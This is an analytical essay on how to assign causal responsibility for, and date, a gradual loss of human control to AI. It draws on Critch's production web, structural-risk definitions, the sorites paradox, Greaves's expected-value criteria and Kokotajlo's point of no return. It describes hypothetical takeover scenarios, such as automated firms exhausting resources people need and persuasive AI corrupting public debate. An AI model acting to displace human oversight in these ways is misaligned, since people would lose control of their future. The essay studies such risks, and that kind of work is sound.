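The same argument seems to give firms a very strong reason for restraint. Suppose a manager believes that one of ten thousand firms will tip society into a permanent loss of control, but has no idea which one. Replacing the firm's staff then carries a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and hardly any saving on wages could justify that risk.

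But the calculation assumes that the manager knows nothing about what other firms will do. If six thousand automated firms are enough to cause the loss and the manager is sure that nearly all ten thousand will automate, abstaining will almost certainly not prevent it. The philosopher Mark Budolfson makes this objection to Kagan with the example of a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that buying one more shirt will not affect how many he prints.

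Hedden replies that real shoppers rarely know where the thresholds are or how close total sales are to them. This reply is good for chicken purchases but weaker for AI, because a manager who doesn't know where the threshold is can still have good reason to expect that competition will lead the other firms to cross it.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky describes the same difficulty with greenhouse gases. If one car trip takes emissions over a threshold, someone else's trip would have done so a moment later without it. But she allows that if world leaders changed their policies and emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, each trip up to then would have made a difference. Likewise, one firm's restraint has a better chance of preventing a loss of control if automation is about to stop spreading near the threshold anyway, perhaps because of an imminent treaty. While automation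 is still spreading quickly, the same restraint would probably only delay the loss of control briefly.

Restraint might also help without making the difference. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), Nefsky argues that an act can contribute to a better outcome even if it doesn't decide which outcome occurs. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, makes the related claim that each harmful act brings a bad outcome closer to happening. When ten developers plan to deploy and six are enough to cause a loss of control, five have to drop out to prevent it. The first to drop out hasn't prevented anything yet, but only four more are now needed. This gives a developer a practical reason to abstain even if it isn't the trigger, as long as there is some chance that others will follow.

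### Robust processes

Critch uses redundancy to explain how AI could lead to human extinction without any one person or machine being the cause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes processes that would continue in much the same way if different people, companies or machines took over the tasks. His examples include wars and economies. A bakery can close without the town running out of bread, because another baker sees an opportunity.

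In one of his stories, companies automate their management because automated companies outperform the others. They increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from the companies outside it. People can't easily tell whether the web benefits them, and no company can realistically leave. The web eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air.

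Redundancy is stronger in the production web than in the ten-developer example, where the other developers would have deployed regardless of what any one developer did. In the production web, a company's restraint gives its rivals a reason to do more. If it turns down a profitable contract, another company takes it and spends the profit on further automation. Stopping the company that was about to cross a threshold might therefore delay the crossing by only a few days.

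A but-for test can still be useful when applied to conditions that all the companies share. Suppose an enforceable treaty would have limited automation everywhere and left people in control. The lack of a treaty then passes the test, even though no company's decision does. But this lack isn't an event and may have lasted for decades, so it explains why people lost control much better than it explains when.

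In response to the production web story, Christiano argued that a company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could join the web and compete as hard as the rest, so it was unclear when the company would start using its resources against their interests. If the shareholders wanted clean air, they could presumably spend some of their profits on it. Critch can answer that one company's shareholders can't easily buy clean air when every other company is polluting it. But the objection does show that competition alone isn't enough for Critch's argument. The process is hard to interrupt because rivals would replace any company that stopped, but it would end in disaster only if shareholders and governments also failed to act together, even with very capable AI to help them.

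### Nobody accountable and nobody decisive

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave such cases their own category. Their *TASRA* (2023) sorts the ways AI could harm whole societies by a series of questions, the first of which is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is no such group, they call the risk "diffusion of responsibility". They point out that an earlier classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy left such cases out because it assumed that the creators of an AI system shared a single intention.

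Whether anyone is accountable is a separate question from whether anyone made the difference. Suppose a hundred volunteers write a dangerous AI system together, each contributing an essential part that nobody else could have written. Every volunteer's work passes the but-for test, though none of them is primarily accountable for the system. If a company instead knowingly releases a dangerous system a week before its rival would have, it is plainly accountable for its own system, even though stopping the company would not have prevented the disaster.

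Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect to have, given what it believes before acting. Suppose one of the ten developers thinks there is an even chance that all ten will deploy and an even chance that only six will. Its degree of responsibility would be 1/5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so its degree of blame is the average, 0.6. Its degree of blame remains 0.6 even if all ten then deploy and its degree of responsibility turns out to be 1/5. Calculating blame from what the developer should have believed would stop it from benefiting from deliberate ignorance. Chockler and Halpern's measure leaves out the agent's intentions and available alternatives, so it isn't a full moral judgment.

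### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already argued that people pay too much attention to the last step before a disaster. Discussions of AI risk usually divided it into misuse, in which someone does harm on purpose, and accidents, in which a system fails. Both categories focus attention on the person or machine that acted last. They wanted people to look also at structure, meaning the circumstances that shape what everyone does. For example, they asked whether AI makes competition look more like a race that only one side can win, or makes systems perform better at the expense of safety.

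Suppose, for example, that AI makes it much easier to find submarines carrying nuclear missiles. A country that relies on its submarines to strike back after an attack may put its other missiles on higher alert. Nobody has misused AI, and the tracking software works perfectly, but a false alarm is now more likely to start a war. Preventing that trigger would help, but the next false alarm would be just as dangerous.

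Structure in this sense can contribute to any disaster, including one with an obvious culprit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that if people use "structural risk" for cases where such causes are especially important, the category's boundaries will be vague.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists structural risks alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. It defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is close to applying a but-for test to each actor and system in turn, and calling the harm structural if none of them passes. The paper concentrates on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment, which makes sense because improving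 one system would not prevent a structural harm.

However, the definition has an odd result. If all ten developers deploy in the same week, the loss of control is structural, because no one developer could have prevented it. If only six deploy, the loss is not structural, because any of them could have prevented it by holding back. Yet the developers may have been under the same competitive pressure in both cases, and the six may have had no way of knowing that no one else would deploy.

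## Dating a loss that is spread over many years

Suppose people lose a tiny amount of influence every day of the forty-year decline. They are clearly in control on the first day and clearly not in control on the last. One day's loss is too small to change whether they are in control, so if they are in control on any given day, they are still in control the day after. Repeating this step about 14,600 times leads to the conclusion that people are in control at the end of the forty years. The same reasoning, working backwards from the last day, leads to the conclusion that they were never in control.

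Dating a gradual loss of control runs into the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In the original, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the same argument works for any word that seems to tolerate small changes, such as "bald", "old" or "blue". "In control" and "disempowered" are also words of this kind. Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument goes wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where, and their answers imply different things about when people lost control.

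### A hidden date or a range of dates

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If it is right, there was a last day on which people were in control, say 4 March in year 23, and the step from "in control that day" to "in control the next day" is false. On this view, the way people use the phrase "in control" fixes the boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out.

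The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains why nobody could know the date. Someone who said on 4 March that people were still in control would have been right, but only by luck, because they would have said the same on 5 March, when it was false. So they didn't know it. A record of every decision made in those forty years wouldn't help. Even epistemicists admit that it is hard to believe there was an exact date, because it is a mystery how the loose way people talk about control could pick out 4 March instead of 5 March.

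Supervaluationism treats vagueness as a gap in what words mean. People have never settled exactly how much influence counts as control, so there are many acceptable places to draw the line. A statement is true if it is true on every acceptable line, false if it is false on every acceptable line, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable lines put the loss of control anywhere from year 18 to year 31. Then it is true that people lost control after year 10 and before year 35, but neither true nor false that they lost it before year 25.

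It is also true that there was a last day of control, because every acceptable line produces one. But different lines produce different days, so it isn't true of any particular day that it was the last, and critics find this combination odd. The paradox also returns at the edge of the range if year 18 is an acceptable place for the line and year 17 is not. MacFarlane (2019) points out in *How to Resist Epistemicism* that the rivals of epistemicism are also committed to unknowable boundaries. He wants a theory without them, but until there is one, a range with hidden ends is only a modest improvement on a hidden date.

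For someone writing a history of the decline, it may not matter much which view is right. A supervaluationist could write "between about year 18 and year 31" and choose year 25 for a chart without making a mistake. An epistemicist would think year 25 was almost certainly wrong, but couldn't offer a better year and would probably print the same chart. Mosdell's (2015) defence of sharp boundaries in *When to think like an epistemicist* suits this situation, because he argues that the commitment to them comes from good practical reasoning and not from metaphysical necessity. Countries similarly set a voting age because elections need a rule, even though nobody thinks that people become mature on their eighteenth birthday.

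Other philosophers treat truth as a matter of degree, so that "people have lost control" might be 0.2 true in year 15 and 0.7 true in year 25. This gives a curve of rising truth over time instead of a single date, though it is hard to say where the numbers would come from.

### Catastrophes as falls in expected value

Greaves also replaces the question of whether people are in control with a quantity that can rise and fall, the expected value of the future. She works through several definitions of an existential catastrophe. One of them applies directly to periods of time. An existential catastrophe occurs between a time t1 and a later time t2 if and only if

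E₁ − E₂ > α × (E₁ − Eₓ)

E₁ and E₂ are the expected values at t1 and t2, calculated from the objective chances at each time. An objective chance, such as a fair coin's even chance of landing heads, doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Eₓ is what the expected value at t1 would be if humanity immediately and painlessly died out, so the difference in the brackets is the value of humanity's future at t1. α is a large fraction below 1. Greaves suggests 90% and says 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks some arbitrariness in choosing α is desirable, because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

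The definition uses objective chances, so it separates a catastrophe from its discovery. In Greaves's case "Secret lock-in", only the inner circle knows that the dictatorship is permanent. The definition dates this catastrophe to the takeover, when the chance of a good future collapses. If the secret leaks thirty years later, the chance of recovery doesn't change, because it is already close to zero. If the definition instead used people's own estimates at each time, it would date the catastrophe to the leak. Similarly, if a study in year 38 of the forty-year decline proved that voters had not affected policy since year 25, the catastrophe would not date from the study's publication.

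In another of her cases, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a regime will very probably last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and a free future was certain before the takeover. The takeover cuts the expected value from 100 to about 1, which is a catastrophe at either value of α. Measuring humanity's potential by the best future still possible would show no loss, because that future is still worth 100.

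Greaves concludes that a loss can count as an existential catastrophe even if recovery isn't literally impossible. Recovery might never be impossible in that sense, since even after extinction an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could bring everyone back. If people overthrew the regime, she would describe a catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event about as good as the catastrophe was bad. Her conclusion is useful for a slow loss of influence, because somebody could always point to a remote chance that people would win it back.

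### Why Greaves prefers another definition

Greaves leans towards a different definition, though she doesn't consider the matter settled, because this one relies on objective chances. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has a chance of 1 at all times, and its expected value never changes. The definition would therefore need chances from a higher-level theory, such as whatever lies behind Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis was between one in three and even. But biology, psychology and the social sciences are all higher-level theories, and they may give different chances. A catastrophe might then have happened according to one theory but not another, which Greaves finds unhelpfully complicated.

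She prefers evidential probabilities, which depend on how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility. Under her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large part of the future's expected value. To test an event, we suppose that it happens, change only what it would cause, and see how far the expected value falls. Discovering the secret lock-in doesn't count as an existential catastrophe because the discovery doesn't cause the lock-in.

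This version has its own problem with dates. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, the evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing. Greaves's most direct answer is to judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it occurred.

Slow losses pose a further difficulty because someone has to name an event before testing it. No single law or purchase in the forty-year decline would pass the test. The decline as a whole might, but then the event is forty years long and may consist largely of people failing to act. Greaves herself finds it natural to say that never settling space would be a non-event. The definition based on periods avoids this difficulty because it needs only two dates and the expected value at each.

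### Losing 5% a year

If extinction has a value of zero, the formula becomes much simpler:

E₂ < (1 − α) × E₁

At α = 0.5, a period contains a catastrophe if expected value falls by more than 50% during it. At α = 0.9, expected value has to fall by more than 90%.

Imagine a history in which expected value starts at 100 and falls by 5% a year for sixty years. It is 51.3 after 13 years and 48.8 after 14. In whole years, the shortest period that contains a catastrophe at α = 0.5 is therefore 14 years, and every 14-year period in the decline contains one. At α = 0.9 the minimum is 45 years, because expected value is 10.5 after 44 years and 9.9 after 45. If the decline had stopped after forty years, 12.9 would have remained, and the loss would have been a catastrophe at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9.

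The definition counts this loss as a catastrophe but doesn't give it a date. At α = 0.5, the first fourteen years qualify as a catastrophe, but so do years 2 to 15 and years 40 to 53. The sixty years can contain four consecutive catastrophes, because the formula compares each period's loss with what was left at the start of that period.

In a second history, expected value stays at 100 until year 30, falls by 95% during that year, and stays at 5 afterwards. Every period that includes year 30 contains a catastrophe at either value of α, and no other period does. The catastrophe happened in year 30, and finer records might narrow it down to a day. This history ends at almost the same value as the steady decline, which leaves 4.6 after sixty years.

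Always measuring from year 0 would give the steady decline a single date for each value of α, year 14 at α = 0.5 and year 45 at α = 0.9. The 31-year difference comes entirely from the choice of α, which Greaves calls arbitrary and which does not affect the date of the sudden loss.

A steady fall in expected value can't have been certain in advance, because expected value already takes account of what is likely to happen later. If it had been certain in year 0 that people would lose their influence over the next forty years, expected value would already have been low in year 0. For expected value to fall by 5% in a year, that year must have gone worse than it might have. For example, each year there might be a one in twenty chance of a reform that raises expected value by 95%, and a fall of 5% if the reform doesn't happen, which averages out to no change. The sixty-year decline then means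 that the reform didn't happen in any of those years.

A slow loss of human influence could appear as a sudden loss of expected value. Suppose a treaty that would have protected human influence fails in year 12, and no similar opportunity is likely to arise. Most of the expected value is lost that year, although people keep most of their influence for another ten years. The catastrophe would then have a fairly precise date, close to the point of no return, even though human influence did not change unusually that year.

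### Other ways to choose a date

Historians and statisticians have other ways to date a change. Three common ones give these results for the two histories of expected value:

| Convention | Falls 5% a year for sixty years | Falls 95% in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of fastest loss | Year 1 | Year 30 |
| Year in which half the total loss is complete | Year 13 | Year 30 |
| Interval from 10% to 90% of the total loss | Year 2 to year 39 | Year 30 |

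The year of fastest loss is useful for finding causes. If influence suddenly falls twice as quickly as before, it makes sense to look for a new law or AI system in that year. In the steady decline, though, year 1 has the largest loss only because there was most to lose at the start, and it accounts for 5 points of a total loss of about 95. The percentage loss is the same in all sixty years, so in real data small fluctuations would probably determine which year had the largest.

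The halfway year is better for putting a loss on a timeline or comparing it with another loss, and small errors about how the loss began or ended hardly change it. But the halfway year isn't known until the loss is over. Historians who thought in year 30 that the decline had finished would have put the halfway point in year 10, and later historians would have had to move it to year 13.

An interval shows most clearly how long the loss took, and a historian can use it to identify the governments and companies that existed at the time. The 10% and 90% cut-offs are arbitrary, and anyone who needs a single date for a chart or a contract must still choose one within the interval. For the steady decline, the interval still seems the least misleading of the three, because anyone who reads "year 2 to year 39" will understand that there was no decisive year.

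### How economists date recessions

Economists already date a diffuse process by convention. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when each recession began and ended. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee considers depth, diffusion and duration, and an extreme reading on one can partly make up for a weak reading on another. The 2020 downturn lasted only two months, but the committee counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

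The committee that dates US recessions counts each one from the month when economic activity peaks to the month when it reaches its lowest point. It looks at several monthly measures, including employment, personal income, consumer spending and industrial production. These don't always turn together, and the committee has no fixed rule for weighting them. It chose June 2009 as the low point of the recession that followed the financial crisis, although payroll employment kept falling for another eight months.

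The committee had dated the start of that recession to a peak in December 2007, and announced this on 1 December 2008, when eleven of the recession's eighteen months had passed. The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, the usual starting date for the acute phase of the financial crisis, came nine months after the peak. These dates are compatible because the committee was looking for the month in which economic activity turned down, not the event that made the crisis acute. An investigator who assumed that the bankruptcy started the recession would have got the order wrong.

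The committee has taken between 4 and 21 months to announce each turning point since 1978. It waits until there is no doubt about the turn and the statistical agencies have had time to revise their data. It has not changed any of the dates it announced in that period.

This convention works partly because the measures come out every month and economists have plenty of earlier recessions for comparison. Economists can also recognise a recession's low point because activity rises afterwards, whereas a permanent loss of influence would have no recovery to mark its end. Few people mind much whether a recession began in November or December, because nobody uses the month to assign blame.

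### The Anthropocene without a start date

Geologists had more trouble agreeing on a date for humanity's transformation of the planet. In 2009 a working group began to collect evidence for a new geological epoch, the Anthropocene, which would follow the Holocene that began about 11,700 years ago. The group eventually proposed 1952 as the start of the Anthropocene, with plutonium from nuclear tests as one of the main markers. The official boundary would have been a thin layer of mud at the bottom of Crawford Lake in Ontario.

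According to *The Battle over the Anthropocene Resumes* (Blizovsky 2026), the Anthropocene Working Group proposed 1952 as the start of the Anthropocene because it wanted a boundary that geologists could identify, at a time when human activity was accelerating. The group didn't think that people had first begun to change their environment that year. In March 2024, the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four, with two abstentions. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS 2024) approved the decision later that month but expected people to go on using the word "Anthropocene".

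The geologist Philip Gibbard, who voted against the proposal, complained that it made the changes look as if they had "suddenly appeared" within his lifetime. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that people had been influencing nature for 40,000 years. Many other starting points are possible. The Breakthrough Institute's *Moving On from the Anthropocene* mentions the use of fire several hundred thousand years ago, the start of farming, the first cities, and the exchange of species between continents after 1492.

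Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues, in *The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval*, compare asking when the Anthropocene started to asking when the English language began. English has several plausible beginnings but no exact starting moment. They prefer to call the Anthropocene an event, as geologists do with the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen built up in the atmosphere over roughly 300 million years. Such an event can have several origins and reach different places at different times. They accept that the changes sped up dramatically in the mid-twentieth century, but they regard this as an intensification of something already under way.

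Jeong (2026), in *The 'Anthropocene' Began in 1952*, reports that an international team again proposed 1952 as the starting date in September 2026. The team argues that if the Anthropocene covers every period in which people affected their environment, the word can't show how different recent change is. A shared starting point would give researchers and officials in different fields a common basis for comparison. Blizovsky reports that in October four researchers called for an independent review of the 2024 vote.

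The two sides agree about most of the history. One side wants a date that marks when human influence began to threaten the stability of the whole planet, while the other thinks any such date would hide what led up to it. A formal epoch needs one boundary for the entire world, so the geologists couldn't compromise on a range of dates.

A date for the loss of human influence to AI would probably be as contentious as the Anthropocene's. If historians dated the forty-year decline to year 23, readers would blame whoever governed then and overlook the ministry that gave AI control of its budget in year 3. The decline might also reach some countries decades before others. But the Anthropocene shows that people can study a slow change and argue about what to do without an official date for it.

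### What could be measured for AI

Nobody can measure the expected value of the future directly, so a committee trying to date a loss caused by AI would have to use measures of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose several for the economy, culture and the state. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge how well many of these systems serve people, because there is often no outside standard for comparison.

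Labour's share of economic output is the measure most ready for use, because its long and stable record in the United States would make a lasting fall easy to see. A committee could date the last peak before the fall, much as the NBER committee dates peaks in economic activity. But this would date a change in who gets paid, which needn't be a loss of control.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from both labour and capital. This would help distinguish an economy in which rich people own the machines from one in which AI systems control the resources. Statisticians would need a rule for dividing the output of firms where people and AI work together, and they would have to keep the same rule for decades, because a change to it could be mistaken for a shift in power.

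Two other economic measures track influence more directly: the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. The spending should be easier to count because payments leave records. But if a manager approves two hundred AI recommendations a day, it isn't obvious who is deciding. An auditor could count how often the manager overrules the AI, but a low count might only mean that the advice is good. Kulveit and colleagues list this problem among the open research questions, asking how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

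The cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content that people create and the prevalence of close relationships between people and AI. These could show when a change began, but they are weak evidence of lost control. Someone who reads only AI-written novels may have chosen them freely, and someone who gets all their opinions from one AI assistant may still write every word they publish.

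For the state, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. Researchers could build a long record of this from old statute books. However, laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. Another proposal is to track the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces. This would show how much governments depend on AI, but not whether officials could still overrule it.

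The most relevant political measure is how far elections and other democratic mechanisms affect outcomes. Researchers could check whether policy changes after voters replace a government, or after public opinion shifts clearly against an existing law. But national elections usually come only every few years, and when a government already wants what its voters want, its policies don't show whether the voters have influence. Researchers might therefore be able to date a loss of political influence to a particular decade, but hardly to a month.

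A committee could combine these measures by adapting the NBER's criteria. It might require a large fall in human influence that lasts for years and affects many countries and more than one of the three systems. Even then, the measures would probably turn at very different times. For example, people's share of major corporate decisions might start to fall in year 2, labour's share of output in year 6, and voters' effect on policy in year 16. The NBER committee can settle on a single month if its measures turn a few months apart, but a compromise date of year 8 would describe none of these changes well. An interval, with separate dates for each system and country, would be more informative.

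Such a committee could date a decline in influence without knowing whether the decline was permanent. If influence were very low in year 40, the measurements up to then could look the same whether or not it recovered by year 60. Kulveit and colleagues also ask at what thresholds human influence would be critically compromised, but they don't propose any. Until someone finds such thresholds, calling the decline an existential catastrophe will require a separate judgment about how likely people are to regain their influence.

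## The point of no return as a substitute for a trigger

Someone deciding what to do about AI may only need to know how long people can still change the outcome, not when human influence crosses a threshold. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that forecasts should try to date the point when people lose that ability, rather than the takeover. He had career plans in mind. A student who spends six years training for AI safety work has wasted the effort if the outcome is settled in year four, even if the takeover comes in year ten.

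Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He gives three examples in which that day comes before AI has any political control.

In one scenario, a company keeps a superhuman AI confined because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. An AI takeover might take years, but nobody can now prevent it. In another, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety methods do, and they are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects won't take the risk seriously.

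Only the first example has an obvious trigger, the rivals' release of their systems, and it comes after the point of no return. The other two can happen without any event that stands out, so the idea of a point of no return seems useful when causes are diffuse. A historian of the forty-year decline could ask when people were last able to turn back, and wouldn't need to find the law or firm that made the difference. The idea also seems to work when causes are redundant. Even if stopping one of five companies would achieve little, there is still a last day on which an agreement among all five would work.

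In support, Kokotajlo quotes Ord, who likewise prefers "the time when you can do something about it" to the time of the event.

Kokotajlo adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years rather than in one day, and that the loss may already have begun. He doesn't say how to choose a date for the point of no return in that case. The word "significantly" in his definition is as vague as "in control", so a slow enough loss raises the sorites paradox again.

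### The falling ball

A reviewer who posted under the article objects that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions, whereas a takeover is a fact about the world. The reviewer gives the example of a falling 1 kg ball, where the point at which it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground is undefined until someone specifies the net that would catch it.

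The ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum each second. (The review gives the net's limit as a force, but momentum is what grows as the ball falls.) A net that can stop 19.6 kg·m/s can no longer catch the ball after 2 seconds, and one that can stop 49 kg·m/s can no longer catch it after 5. If the ball falls from a 200-metre tower, it lands after about 6.4 seconds with either net. Nothing happens to the ball at 2 seconds or at 5. It would be odd to use the ball's point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net's strength.

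The reviewer also thinks a pessimist should place most of the lost opportunities in the past. On this view, people lost some chance of a good outcome when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Although a historian could date a takeover to the day, no single date could summarise these losses.

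Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with almost everything in the objection and had not meant the point of no return as an objective fact. The "we" in his article is a group, or even one person, with some influence over the future. He measures the loss against the influence this group has now, so it doesn't matter how much the ancient Greeks had. The group reaches the point of no return when it has lost most of its current influence.

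This is sensible for planning, because nobody can act in 1960. But a date measured from the present changes as time passes. If a group's influence falls by 5% a year, like expected value in the earlier example, and "most" means 90%, the point of no return is always 45 years away, however little influence remains. A historian would have to choose a starting year, and the date of the point of no return would depend on that choice.

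Whether a point of no return has passed also depends on who "we" refers to. Kokotajlo mentions that a community of AI safety researchers could lose its influence by quarrelling. If that happened while governments could still easily stop a takeover, it would be a point of no return for the researchers' plans but not for humanity.

The reply did not satisfy the reviewer, who suspected that influence in the real world is too complicated to have an identifiable point of no return. That may be right for most slow losses of influence, though it depends on the case. If a government replaced all its soldiers with machines in one summer, protesters might lose most of their power that summer, and it would be reasonable to date the point of no return to within a few months.

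### Safe states and doomed ones

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, can define a point of no return precisely. It starts with a description of how a system changes, a set of acceptable states, and the actions people can take. The viability kernel is the set of acceptable states from which some course of action keeps the system acceptable indefinitely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a paper on safe control, explains that avoiding failure at each step isn't enough, because a system can enter states that "have not failed yet but from which failure can no longer be ...". A system passes its point of no return when it leaves the kernel, which can happen while its current state is still acceptable.

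*Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a lake. Phosphorus from farms and other human activities runs into the water, and too much of it harms wildlife and annoys residents and tourists. Everyone wants the concentration to stay below a limit, but the farmers need to release a minimum amount to stay in business, and they can change the amount only gradually. It may therefore be too late to keep the concentration below the limit even while the lake is still clean. Even if the farmers cut back as fast as they have agreed to, the concentration will pass the limit before the inflow is low enough.

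A committee that finds its lake outside the kernel can accept a dirtier lake or less farming, allow faster cuts, or alter the lake itself, which is usually hardest. Each of these changes the kernel, and the new kernel could contain the lake. The theory therefore already incorporates the reviewer's objection, since nobody can calculate the kernel without first listing the interventions.

The same method can be applied to an invented measure of human influence. Suppose influence starts at 100 and falls by 5 points a year, and people can't recover it once it drops below 20. Reforms can't halt the fall at once. They can only slow it, by up to 0.5 points a year in each year that they continue. The influence that people lose while stopping the fall is

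v² / (2a)

where v is the speed of the fall when the reforms begin and a is how much they slow it each year. Here that is 25 points over ten years. People must therefore begin while influence is at least 45, which means by year 11. In year 12 influence is 40, twice the critical level, and it is too late. Without reforms, influence would reach 20 in year 16.

The point of no return in this example has an exact date, five years before the threshold, but no event marks it, since year 11 is like years 10 and 12. The date also doesn't explain why influence was falling. Unlike a trigger, which is supposed to set something off, the point of no return is only the time after which a remedy no longer works.

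Alvarez and colleagues also consider a committee whose members disagree about how the lake works. They look for the "guaranteed" kernel, the states from which people can keep the lake acceptable when all the members' models are taken into account. In the influence example, an adviser who thought reforms only half as effective would put the last safe year at 6 instead of 11, and a government that wanted to satisfy both advisers would have to begin by year 6. Planning for every model is cautious, but one sufficiently pessimistic model can rule out every starting date. If a third adviser thought reforms a quarter as effective, it would have been too late from the start.

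### The last year to start cutting emissions

Climate scientists have calculated points of no return in this way. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) asked how late people could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen limit. They built a simple model with random variation that reproduces the average and spread of a large set of climate simulations. In the model, emissions grow by 1% a year until action begins, and then the share of renewable energy rises by a fixed number of percentage points a year.

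These are the dates for a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, without technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air:

| Speed of action | 50% chance of success | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| All emissions stop at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

The dates span 34 years, although the climate model and the temperature limit are the same. Raising the renewable share by 5 percentage points a year instead of 2 delays the date by ten years. Accepting a one-in-three risk of failure instead of one in ten delays it by nine. By these figures, at 2 points a year, a government that wants a 95% chance of staying within the limit has already missed its date, while one that accepts even odds has until 2040. Even 2 points a year is ambitious, because the renewable share rose by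 less than half a point in the decade before 2015.

Heavy use of carbon removal delays the 2035 date to 2042. Small changes to the model's parameters mostly move the dates by less than five years, so the choice of policy and acceptable risk usually matters more. For the stricter limit of 1.5°C, using an eighteenth-century "pre-industrial" baseline instead of a nineteenth-century one moves one of the dates from 2022 to 2016.

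The bottom row gives an outer limit that doesn't depend on politics, because nobody can cut emissions faster than by stopping them all at once. AI has no useful equivalent. A commenter in the discussion of Kokotajlo's article notes that, in the widest sense of "could", someone could always write the code for a safe and powerful AI. In that sense, people never reach a point of no return as long as anyone can still write code. A date for AI therefore depends on a judgment about which actions are realistic, and people will disagree about that more than about the physics of carbon dioxide.

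Mathias, Anderies and Janssen (2017), in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, apply viability theory to the climate. They start with the limits they want to respect and work backwards to find every state from which some policy can still keep within them. In their model, the set of such states shrinks over time, by an amount that depends on how quickly people can cut emissions. If effective policies begin only after 2035, carbon dioxide exceeds 550 parts per million on every path.

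They also tested a much stricter goal, a return to 350 parts per million by 2100. No policy starting from 2010 conditions achieved it, even with triple the assumed capacity to cut emissions. It became possible once they allowed for removing more carbon dioxide than people released. Whether people in 2010 had passed the point of no return therefore depended on whether the available interventions included net carbon removal, which relied on technology that hardly existed at that scale.

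Whether a point of no return has passed also depends on the goal. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that scientists no longer think warming can be limited to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The lowest peak in the updated scenarios is about 1.7°C, but some scenarios still return to 1.5°C by 2100 through carbon removal. On this assessment, it is too late to stay below 1.5°C but not too late to end the century there. Similarly, a system can pass a threshold and still recover if conditions improve soon enough.

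### How many have to act

The climate calculations treat humanity as one actor that can decide to cut emissions. When there are many actors, it may be that none of them could ever have stopped the process alone, although all of them together still can.

Suppose ten equally powerful blocs of countries share the task in the influence example. Each can slow the fall by 0.05 points a year in each year of its reforms, so all ten together can achieve the earlier figure of 0.5.

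| Blocs that join | Influence lost before the fall stops | Latest time to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | Year 11 |
| 7 | 36 | Just before year 9 |
| 5 | 50 | Year 6 |
| 4 | 63 | Halfway between years 3 and 4 |
| 3 or fewer | More than 80 | Too late from the start |

No bloc ever had the power to stop the decline alone, so none could say when it lost that power. In year 8, any seven blocs acting together can still stop the decline, but it is too late for any group of six. The point of no return therefore depends on how much cooperation is assumed, and it may have to be given as a table like this one.

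The number of blocs needed for success grows over time. In year 2, six of the ten could refuse without making success impossible. During the last six months before year 11, all ten are needed, so any one refusal makes success impossible and passes the but-for test. Yet the blocs that refused in year 2 helped to create that situation, so it would be unfair to blame only the last bloc to refuse.

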